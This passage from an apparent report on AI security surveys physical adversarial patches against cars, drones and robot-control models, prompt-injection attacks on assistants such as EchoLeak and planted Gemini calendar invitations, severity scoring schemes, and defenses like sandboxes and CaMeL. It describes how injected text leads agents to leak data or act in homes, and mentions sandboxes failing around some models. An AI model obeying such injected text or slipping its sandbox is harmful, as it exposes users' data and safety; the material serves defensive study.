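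If a drone has no reason to follow directions written on a roof, a simple defense would be to tell its model to ignore all writing. This wouldn't work for a car, which has to read speed limits and detour signs, just as a mail agent has to read email. A car might check signs against a map, but the map may not yet include genuine signs at new roadworks.

Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the instructions the developer gave the model and can test signs on it in advance. Someone without this knowledge would probably do worse. But the attacker doesn't need to touch the vehicle or break into its software, and can remove the sign afterward. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand what a sign was for.

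### Drones that follow a person

Some drones automatically follow a person at a steady distance. The software draws a box around the person in each picture and moves the drone to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as having moved away and flies the drone closer.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to make a drone's tracker draw too small a box around its target. An object's width in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box is half the correct width, a drone that is supposed to stay 10 meters away will settle at 5 meters. If the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, the drone will keep coming closer.

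The researchers built a drone whose tracking model they knew in full. In flight tests, the umbrella always drew it close enough for someone to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They then tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1, without access to their models, and demonstrated captures and crashes. These flights are stronger evidence of physical effects than most of the driving research, because the drones moved in response to the attack.

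Repeated pictures helped the simulated cars, which could register a stop sign from a single correct detection, but they helped the attacker against these drones because each error moved the drone closer.

Whether the result is harmful depends partly on who is flying the drone. Police departments use such drones to follow people, and a suspect could capture one. Stalkers also use them, and Xie and colleagues point out that a victim could use the umbrella in self-defense and perhaps recover evidence of who was flying the drone.

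### Models that turn language into robot motion

A vision-language-action model extends a model for pictures and text so that it can control a robot. It takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces the robot's next movements. It repeats this with new pictures until the task is finished. Because the pictures show the robot's surroundings, an attacker may be able to change the model's input by altering those surroundings, without changing the instruction.

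Researchers have tried to make these attacks require less knowledge of the particular robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches meant to carry over from one model to another. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) extends the idea to different tasks, with a patch that disrupts the handling of objects the attacker has chosen. It also covers world action models, another kind of model that controls robots from pictures and instructions. A patch that works across models and tasks could cause more widespread harm, since an attacker could use it in many workplaces without first studying each robot.

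Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker could see everything the robot's camera would record during the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first part of the recording. The attacker had to choose a patch based on that footage and couldn't change it afterward. The patches still greatly reduced how often robots finished their tasks, both in simulation and with real robots.

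A failed task may do no harm. If a robot arm misses a cup, someone can run the task again. An attacker who can choose the robot's movement is more dangerous, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches meant to give an attacker that control. The attacker can place one patch where the robot's camera will see it but can't alter the model, the instruction or the robot's position. The researchers considered white-box and black-box attackers.

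Even when an attacker can choose a robot's movement, the harm may be trivial or serious, depending on the robot. An arm that opens its gripper may drop a sponge or a flask of acid, and a sudden swing is much more dangerous if the arm is heavy and someone is standing next to it. To estimate the harm, a factory would need to know how fast and forcefully its robot can move, and how close people come to it.

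### With and without a driver

Driver-assistance systems on sale today can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A driver who corrects the car's mistake in time can prevent a crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied how much this supervision helps. They simulated OpenPilot, software that adds automated steering and speed control to more than 300 car models.

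The simulated car drove at 50 mph toward slower traffic. The researchers fed its software false distances to the car ahead or false information about the road's curve, with errors as large as patches had caused in earlier studies. A simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a warning or other sign of danger, such as an unsafe following distance. In some runs, the car also had automatic emergency braking. Timely driver action and automatic braking both helped prevent crashes, and in some situations these basic measures worked better than a defense based on machine learning.

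Attacks on steering were harder to stop, although very alert drivers did much better. A car in a typical lane has a little less than a meter on each side. A sideways acceleration of only 0.3 meters per second squared, about 3% of gravity, would move it 94 centimeters in 2.5 seconds, so the car could be leaving its lane just as the driver begins to respond.

The simulated driver always responded to the danger. Real drivers may take longer than 2.5 seconds, especially if the system has worked well for months and they have stopped paying close attention. The experiment is good evidence that prompt supervision helps, but it doesn't establish how often real drivers respond promptly.

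Automatic braking is most useful when it doesn't depend on the camera model under attack. If it relies on that model's false distance, the brakes may come on too late or not at all. Chen and colleagues compared emergency braking that used the corrupted data with braking that had its own secure source, and concluded that independent sensors are critical. Some cars also turn off emergency braking while driver assistance is on. Adding another camera may not solve the problem, because certain patterns can mislead different methods of judging distance. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, which could cause a collision.

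Safety measures can also conflict. OpenPilot's software limits braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, which reduces the danger if an attack makes the car brake for no reason. But stopping from 50 mph at that rate takes about 71 meters, which may be too far in a real emergency. In their simulation, Chen and colleagues gave automatic emergency braking priority over this limit. The manufacturer of a real car has to set the priority in advance, without knowing whether the car will brake for no reason or brake too gently in an emergency.

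A driverless car has nobody to correct it in those seconds. Suppose a supervising driver prevents nine out of ten crashes that an attack would otherwise cause. Removing the driver would make a crash ten times as likely, unless the rest of the car improved. Vehicle safety ratings account for whether a driver could regain control for the same reason. A driverless car may compensate with a map of known stop signs or with sensors other than cameras. The four-car test can't show how well this works, because the researchers found no evidence that those cars combined the camera with other sources to recognize signs, and no map would have included the temporary signs on the roof.

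Driverless cars on public roads already carry this risk. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that Tesla has deployed its Cybercab in Austin and that Amazon's Zoox has received federal approval for its own vehicles. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla complied with safety standards. The investigation is about certification, and nothing in it suggests that anyone has attacked the cars.

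Nobody has publicly traced a real crash to an adversarial input, but perception errors have killed people without one. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test vehicle's software failed to classify a woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and the vehicle struck and killed her. An attack that caused the same error could be just as severe. Such attacks may be rare because anyone at the roadside has easier ways to cause a crash, such as knocking over a stop sign.

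The absence of known cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be if the attacks left lasting traces. An attacker can stop projecting a sign or remove a sticker before investigators arrive. To identify the cause, investigators would need the car's camera images and the version of the model running at the time. If either is missing, a successful attack could look like an ordinary software error.

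## Rating severity

Few attacks on AI systems have led to documented losses, so companies and regulators usually have to rate severity before any harm occurs. The rating can determine which flaws a company fixes first, what it pays the people who report them, and which laws apply. The main rating schemes all factor in deployment, but they differ in which facts about it they use and who supplies those facts.

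### Microsoft's classification

In 2023, Microsoft extended its ratings for software flaws to AI, making the severity of a manipulated response depend on how the product uses it. If only the attacker sees the response, as when someone gets a chatbot to insult them, Microsoft doesn't count the problem as a vulnerability. To count, text put in front of a model must substantially change the model's behavior, and an altered image must consistently cause wrong outputs and demonstrably affect security.

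In its current, more specific table, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can use it to take another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft rates adversarial examples, such as doctored photographs, the same way.

By these rules, EchoLeak was rated critical, while the leak that Varonis found in Copilot Personal would be rated important because the victim had to click a link. Yet that click could expose the victim's connected mail, files and calendar, which may be a larger loss than EchoLeak could cause. Requiring a click makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't reduce the damage if it does, so Microsoft's ratings mix severity with likelihood. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the ratings a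 poor measure of damage.

The distinction also affects what researchers earn. In late 2024, Microsoft offered $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw of this kind in Copilot, $12,000 for an important one, and nothing for less severe ones. These rates give researchers a good reason to look for attacks that need no click.

Microsoft handles harmful content separately and doesn't assign it a severity. It decides whether to investigate a report based on factors such as how detailed the response is and whether the information is already public. The content categories include election falsehoods, encouragement of self-harm, and information about chemical or biological weapons that isn't readily available. The last category covers a case that the 2023 rule about attackers would miss. A person who extracts weapons instructions from a chatbot may be the only one who sees them, but other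 people could die as a result.

### CVSS and the operator's share of the score

Most of the software industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the vendor normally supplies the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. Some of these cover how easily an attacker can exploit it, including how close the attacker must be, what protections they must get past, what conditions must hold, what account access they need, and how much a user must help. The others cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data and behavior stay correct) and availability. Version 4.0 rates these losses once for the flawed system and again for any other systems the attack reaches.

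The base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all deployments. Environmental metrics adapt it to one deployment, and only the operator can supply them. A company whose assistant searches only published manuals could lower the confidentiality impact, while a hospital whose assistant searches patient records would leave it high. Threat metrics record whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so. If nobody fills in these two groups, the calculation uses the worst case for both.

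Most people see only the base score. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes base metrics and leaves the environmental ones to its users. The security company Rapid7 (2023) warned that a base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* also recommends adding the other metrics. But an operator can't fill those in accurately without first listing what its agent can reach.

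Version 4.0 also made the scale more suitable for machinery. SecurityWeek reported that it added safety values to the environmental metrics and to a new group, the supplemental metrics. Supplemental metrics never change the score, so if the maker of a robot arm uses one to warn that a flaw could injure people, the published score stays the same. The score rises only if the factory records the danger in its own environmental metrics. This makes sense because the factory knows whether people work beside the arm, but a factory that relies on the published score will miss the danger.

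The operator can record in a CVSS score that an injury is possible, but not how many people might be injured. FIRST's scale also excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost, so the score leaves out much of the extent of the harm.

### EchoLeak's score

Microsoft scored EchoLeak with version 3.1 of the scale, although version 4.0 had been available for 19 months. The official record, reproduced by GCVE, also contains an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD. The record has no version 4.0 score.

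| Metric | What it covers | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | How hard the attack is to carry out | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component | Changed | Unchanged |
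| Confidentiality | Loss of secrets | High | High |
| Integrity | Unauthorized changes | Low | None |
| Availability | Loss of service | None | None |
| Base score | | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The first four values combine into an exploitability score of 3.9 in both assessments. The impact score is 4.7 with Microsoft's values and 3.6 with NIST's. Version 3.1 adds the two scores together and, if the scope has changed, multiplies the total by 1.08. The result is rounded up to one decimal place:

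$$1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.29 \rightarrow 9.3, \qquad 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5$$

Most of the gap comes from scope. Changing only the scope value would raise NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2. Scope is hard to judge here because it depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches are one system or two. Either answer is defensible, since the mailbox is a separate product with its own access rules, but reading it is part of Copilot's normal function.

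Microsoft's entry also recorded that an official fix existed and that nobody had published working exploit code. Version 3.1 uses these facts to calculate a lower, temporal score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later Copilot flaw with the same values and a temporal score of 8.1, so EchoLeak's would also be 8.1. None of the three numbers reflects a particular customer's situation, so a company whose Copilot could find merger plans would see the same 9.3 as one whose Copilot could find only canteen menus.

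Scoring EchoLeak under version 4.0 would still have required judgment. That version divides user interaction into none, passive and active, and EchoLeak worked only after an employee had asked Copilot a question. That would probably count as passive, since the employee did nothing unusual. Attack complexity would be harder to rate. Version 4.0 rates it high when an attacker has to get around security measures, and EchoLeak got past several. But FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the default defenses, and to rate complexity low if the attack then works every time.

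### AIVSS and what agents add

CVSS has no metric for how much a system does without supervision. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover this. The current version is dated March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

OWASP starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, B. The scorer rates the system 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten amplification factors, such as its tools and its memory, and F is the sum of these ratings. The threat multiplier T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor M is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

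$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

The part in brackets is the CVSS score plus a share of the gap between that score and 10. This share is zero if the system scores zero on every factor.

Suppose a hidden line of text on a web page can mislead a model, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3. One company uses the model in a chatbot that answers questions in plain text, and another uses it in an agent that sends mail and edits a customer database. The values below are invented but follow OWASP's definitions.

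| Factor | What earns a full point | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on critical systems without approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
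| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other users' roles | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works with many other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| Total, F | | 2.0 | 6.5 |

With a working demonstration and weak safeguards, the chatbot scores

$$5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.20 \times 0.97 = 6.2$$

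and the agent scores

$$5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 8.3$$

The same flaw therefore has medium severity in the chatbot and high severity in the agent. Strong safeguards would lower the agent's score to 5.5, below that of the unprotected chatbot.

The example keeps the CVSS score fixed to isolate the effect of the factors. A real scorer would probably raise it for the agent, because OWASP advises counting the impact on every system the agent can reach. The agent's tools would then count twice, once in the CVSS score and again in the tools factor.

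All ten factors also have equal weight, which can produce odd results. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 and the assistant has no relevant tools, but its memory, opacity and other traits raise the final score to 7.1, which is high. OWASP concludes that the deployment is the main source of risk and recommends constraining the assistant rather than only patching the flaw. That may be good advice, but the score measures how agent-like the assistant is more than how much harm its answers could do. If people used the assistant only for film recommendations, a high rating would be hard to justify.

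In another example, false data leads an agent to shut off a city's water supply. This scores 9.2, slightly below the 9.3 for an attack in which someone uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive. The scorers recorded high losses of integrity and availability for the water system but no effect on any other system, so the score does not account for the people left without water.

The mitigation factor has a larger effect than any of these choices. Because it multiplies the whole score, a flaw with strong safeguards can't score above 6.7, which is medium, even if a successful attack would be catastrophic. An operator who overestimates its safeguards could therefore rate its most dangerous flaw as medium. OWASP reduces this risk by having scorers assume safeguards are weak unless they can show otherwise. It also calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations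 report their experience.

### Arithmetic on ranked categories

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are critical.

The caveat also applies to the formula itself. Scoring a partly autonomous agent 0.5 and a fully autonomous one 1 assumes that full autonomy adds exactly twice as much risk as partial autonomy. Adding the factors together assumes that a point for opacity adds as much risk as a point for tools. OWASP offers no measurements to support either assumption, and different numbers could change how the same flaws rank.

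Using only the severity bands avoids false precision, but near a boundary, a small difference in scoring can still change the rating. In the example of the assistant with the shifted goal, lowering one factor by half a point would reduce the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from high to medium. Two careful scorers could easily differ by half a point on how traceable a model's decisions are.

OWASP is also working on a decision tree for agents, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). A scorer answers a few questions, and the combination of answers leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately. The method involves no multiplication, so scorers don't have to treat the categories as quantities, but they still have to answer the questions consistently.

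### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers do a similar ranking before a car goes on sale. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has them rate hazards, such as the car failing to brake at a junction, instead of individual software flaws.

Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for potentially fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, where anyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where hardly anyone could. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously the company has to develop and test the parts involved. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality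 control.

If none of a hazard's classes is zero, adding the class numbers gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Suppose engineers rate a missed stop sign as S3 and E4, because a crash could kill someone and cars reach junctions very often. If most drivers would notice and brake in time, controllability is C2 and the hazard is level C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, and the same error by the same model is level D. Bumping a wall while parking might be S1, E4 and C2, which gives level A.

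Rating controllability is useful because engineers must consider what happens after the model makes an error. None of the software scales has a direct equivalent, although the concept applies to software too. For example, a mail agent that holds messages for ten minutes so that the user can cancel them is easier to control than one that sends them immediately.

Exposure is less suited to rating attacks. It reflects how often a dangerous situation arises in normal driving, but an attacker can choose the situation. Engineers might rate exposure to a steep hill with a hidden junction as E1 because the combination is rare, but an attacker might put the stickers there because a missed sign would be deadly. The standard covers malfunctions, and carmakers use a separate one, ISO/SAE 21434, for cyberattacks.

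### A risk assessment of Google's assistants

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to AI assistants. The researchers attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini by planting text in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, using only their own accounts. If the user later asked about meetings or mail, for instance, the assistant would read the planted text and might follow it. The researchers assessed 14 threats, some of which had physical effects. In their demonstrations, the assistant opened windows in an apartment, turned on a boiler and started a video call that showed the user.

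They rated the impact of each threat on the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four ratings. For example, a financial loss was minor below $100 and critical above $10,000. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. The scores covered the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attack needed, how often an attacker could try it, and what the user had to do. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

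| Threat | Rating before fixes | Estimated rating after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Showing offensive content, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
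| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 threats, or 71%, rated high or worse before any fixes, though the paper's summary gives 73%. The ratings were high largely because the attacks were easy. An attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, and the victim only had to ask a routine question.

The ratings in the last column are estimates and didn't come from new attacks. Nassi and colleagues assumed that the assistant had five protections, such as isolating the parts that read mail from the parts that control the home. They kept the impact of each threat the same but lowered the likelihood from very likely to unlikely, because they judged that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialized processors and months of preparation.

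That judgment is open to doubt. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the published defenses they designed attacks against, and some contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition broke strong models by hand. The six scores also average 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for moderately likely. If an attacker needed slightly less equipment, one score would rise by one point, and six threats would move from medium to high.

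Google told the researchers that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text, and had tested these measures internally. These only partly match the five protections in the estimate, so the last column doesn't describe Google's assistants after the fixes.

Some of the impact ratings are questionable too. The scale lists disinformation as an example of a minor effect on a user's mental health, but the researchers rated its impact negligible. A minor rating would have raised the risk from low to medium. They also measured only the harm to one user, which is reasonable for an assistant's owner but leaves out the effect if thousands of people receive the same false story.

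### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act grades AI systems by use and sets their makers' duties accordingly. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties for "high-risk" ones, and imposes light duties or none for most others. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring exams, judging whether people can get credit, and running critical infrastructure. The same model is therefore normally high-risk when it ranks CVs but not when it summarizes the news.

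Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to a degree that suits their purpose. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or behavior, and the article specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so developers and regulators will have to decide how much resistance is appropriate for each use, probably with the help of technical standards.

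The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Cars are mostly outside this part of the Act because they have their own approval rules.

The Act and AIVSS can rank two systems in opposite orders. A tool that only displays scores for job applicants has few of the traits that raise an AIVSS score, but the Act treats it as high-risk because it can deprive people of a livelihood. A coding agent that can erase a company's database would have a high AIVSS score, but general coding isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Neither ranking is wrong, because the Act protects the safety and rights of people, including applicants who never chose the system, while AIVSS helps an operator find flaws that would let an attacker do a lot.

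### Disagreement, change and harm to society

Scorers disagree even when they have the same facts. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) reports 82.2% agreement between Microsoft's values and NIST's. That figure covers Microsoft's software in general, most of which is easier to divide into separate systems than an AI assistant. The decision-tree method doesn't prevent disagreement either. CISA used it for EchoLeak and recorded the technical impact first as partial, then three days later as total, according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE 2025 32711*.

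Such disagreements matter less when people use ratings to sort a long list of flaws. A company that fixes everything rated high or critical within a week would have acted on EchoLeak with either score. Disagreements matter more when a rating triggers a payment or a legal duty, because a dispute over one metric can be worth thousands of dollars. If scorers publish the value they chose for each metric, readers can see what they disagreed about and substitute their own judgment.

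A score can also become outdated. CVSS base scores are meant to stay constant, so the published score for a flaw in an agent doesn't change when the agent is connected to a new database. OWASP tells organizations to score a system again when they add tools, models, memory or connections to other systems, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular reviews. It also warns that components can create risks in combination that none of them has alone. This is sound advice for a company with a security team, but people who assemble their own agents can add a tool in a minute, and few will recalculate ten factors afterward.

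Estimates of likelihood also go out of date. In November 2026, GCVE's record for EchoLeak listed a 7.2% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, a figure produced by an automated forecasting system. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier, so the figure can't describe a current danger to customers. STAR Labs lists a 0.5% chance for the later Copilot flaw with the same severity values. Flaws with identical severity can therefore have very different forecasts, and a forecast is not much use unless you know whether the flaw still exists.

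Harm to society is harder to fit into these schemes than a changing deployment. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that CVSS works well when an injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, because that is a loss of confidentiality, but not when a chatbot produces hateful language, because no data has leaked and the service still runs. The same words would also do very different damage in an advertisement for a children's book and on a company's internal page. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws and sells companies custom severity tables for such cases, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. However, Microsoft's decision not to rate the severity of harmful content points to the same difficulty.

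Many companies don't accept reports of these harms. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Of the policies, 71% covered prompt injection, 45% covered harmful outputs and 27% covered jailbreaks. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks explicitly, so those percentages can describe only a minority of them. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a database of 1,130 incidents recorded by the end of 2024. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, although more policies covered prompt injection than harmful outputs.

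The incident database may exaggerate this difference, because journalists can see an offensive answer and write about it, while a stolen file may never become public. Even if the database undercounts technical attacks, a company can't compare harmful content with other problems using a scheme that can't rate that content.

A custom table lets a company make that comparison, but ratings are then no longer on a common scale. A bank and a game maker could rate the same flaw differently, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the difference came from their deployments or their priorities. Intigriti bases its ratings on what a flaw would have cost its customer. Harm to a rejected job applicant, or to a person whose intimate photograph gets past a filter, would then count only to the extent that it costs the company money.

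## System designs that limit or amplify damage

A company that considers its agent a serious risk can wait for a better model or change the system around the one it has. System changes can protect the company even when the model fails, but they usually add expense, make the agent less convenient to use, or prevent it from doing some tasks.

### Permissions, isolation and backups

The easiest change is usually to remove permissions the agent doesn't need. If a mail agent's job is to write drafts, its operator can let it save messages but not send them. A hijacked agent could still put a false statement in a draft, and a hurried user might send it.

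An assistant with few permissions can still do a lot of harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that can only search for files and move them. It needs both abilities to tidy a downloads folder, but they would also let it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The operator therefore has to restrict which folders the assistant can reach as well as which commands it can use.

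A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach, including other files, machines and networks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an agent that analyzes a company's data is just as useful when its code runs in a sandbox. The sandbox keeps harmful code away from live systems, but the agent can still reveal data in its answers and charts, because it needs that data to do its work.

Sandboxes also take effort to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. OpenClaw can run its tools in separate containers, but the security company Sophos notes that users have to turn this on and that OpenClaw's documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". Sandboxes can also fail, as those around Mythos 5.1 and Copilot did.

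Limiting an agent's outgoing connections makes data theft harder. An operator can let the agent contact only approved servers, though this also blocks legitimate sites that nobody has approved yet. A single approved service that forwards data elsewhere can defeat the restriction. In the EchoLeak exploit, an approved Microsoft service passed data to an outsider.

Backups can undo damage to data only if a company keeps them for longer than it takes to notice the damage. If it keeps daily backups for 30 days and takes 45 days to notice that an agent changed a supplier's bank details, every remaining backup contains the false details. A log of individual changes, stored where the agent can't edit it, would let the company restore the correct ones. Neither backups nor logs can reverse a leak or recover a payment, so delaying outgoing data and payments is more useful. A bank that holds the first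 payment to any new account for a day gives its customer time to cancel.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

These measures restrict an agent all the time, but a system can instead restrict it according to what it has read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

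| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trick a user into requesting a listed action | Developers have to write every action in advance |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of a message | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
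| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified | Only some tasks divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another has tools but never sees the text | Supply false content, such as a wrong address | The system is harder to build |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any data arrives | Change the data the program handles | The model has to foresee every step |
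| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step | The answer may miss details of the request |

If a user asks an agent that plans first to email today's schedule to their boss, the agent will commit to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a recipient or a step, but it can still change the text of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a message the user never meant to send.

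With the map-reduce design, an agent that collects invoices can use a separate model for each file to decide whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly included. Its author could get the same result by sending an ordinary fake invoice, so the attacker gains almost nothing. However, the design wouldn't suit a user who wants the agent to read the invoices and decide what to do about them.

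Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. Their designs therefore limit what an agent can do, which may matter little to a company that needs an agent for only one job.

### One request through CaMeL

The most developed of these systems is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains how CaMeL would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

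The first model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder there. The model writes the whole program, including the reminder's subject and text, before the email is opened, so nothing in the email can add a step or change the wording.

An interpreter, ordinary software rather than a model, then runs the program. It fetches the email and marks its contents as untrusted. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the result has the form of an email address and marks it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.

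Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule that the user must trust the recipient. It sends the reminder if Bob is on the user's list of trusted recipients, and otherwise asks the user.

An attacker who wrote the email might get the second model to return their own address. The original dual LLM design did not track where the address came from, so it would have sent the message to the attacker. CaMeL would stop and ask the user about an unfamiliar address. The attacker could still name a colleague on the trusted list, who would then receive Bob's reminder. That is harmless for a reminder but could be serious for a message about salaries.

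On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The protected agent also processed and produced nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive. No injection succeeded within the threat model that CaMeL's designers set.

CaMeL isn't designed to stop false text. If the user asks what an email says, the second model can return a misleading summary, and the program will display it. Two demonstrated attacks can also leak private information indirectly. In one, the attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the data.

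Someone also has to write and update the rules. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system hard to understand, so he worries about any design that requires ordinary users to write security policies. Good default rules would help, but they can't specify which people a particular user trusts.

### Tests of defenses outside the model

CaMeL is one of several defenses that use software outside the model to decide which actions to allow. Its results on AgentDojo may overstate how well it works, because the user's request determines the steps in most of that benchmark's tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. In these tasks, agents also have to follow some legitimate instructions from third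 parties, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in.

Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with what content, and a model can update the rules during the task. DRIFT makes a plan first, then uses a model to judge whether departures from it are acceptable. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

| Defense | Tasks finished with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
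| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in this comparison. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore uninformative, since an agent that can't complete the user's tasks may also be unable to carry out the attacker's. The test was also somewhat unfavorable to cautious designs, because Li and colleagues told agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. Some of the team had built DRIFT, which preserved the most usefulness of the three designs.

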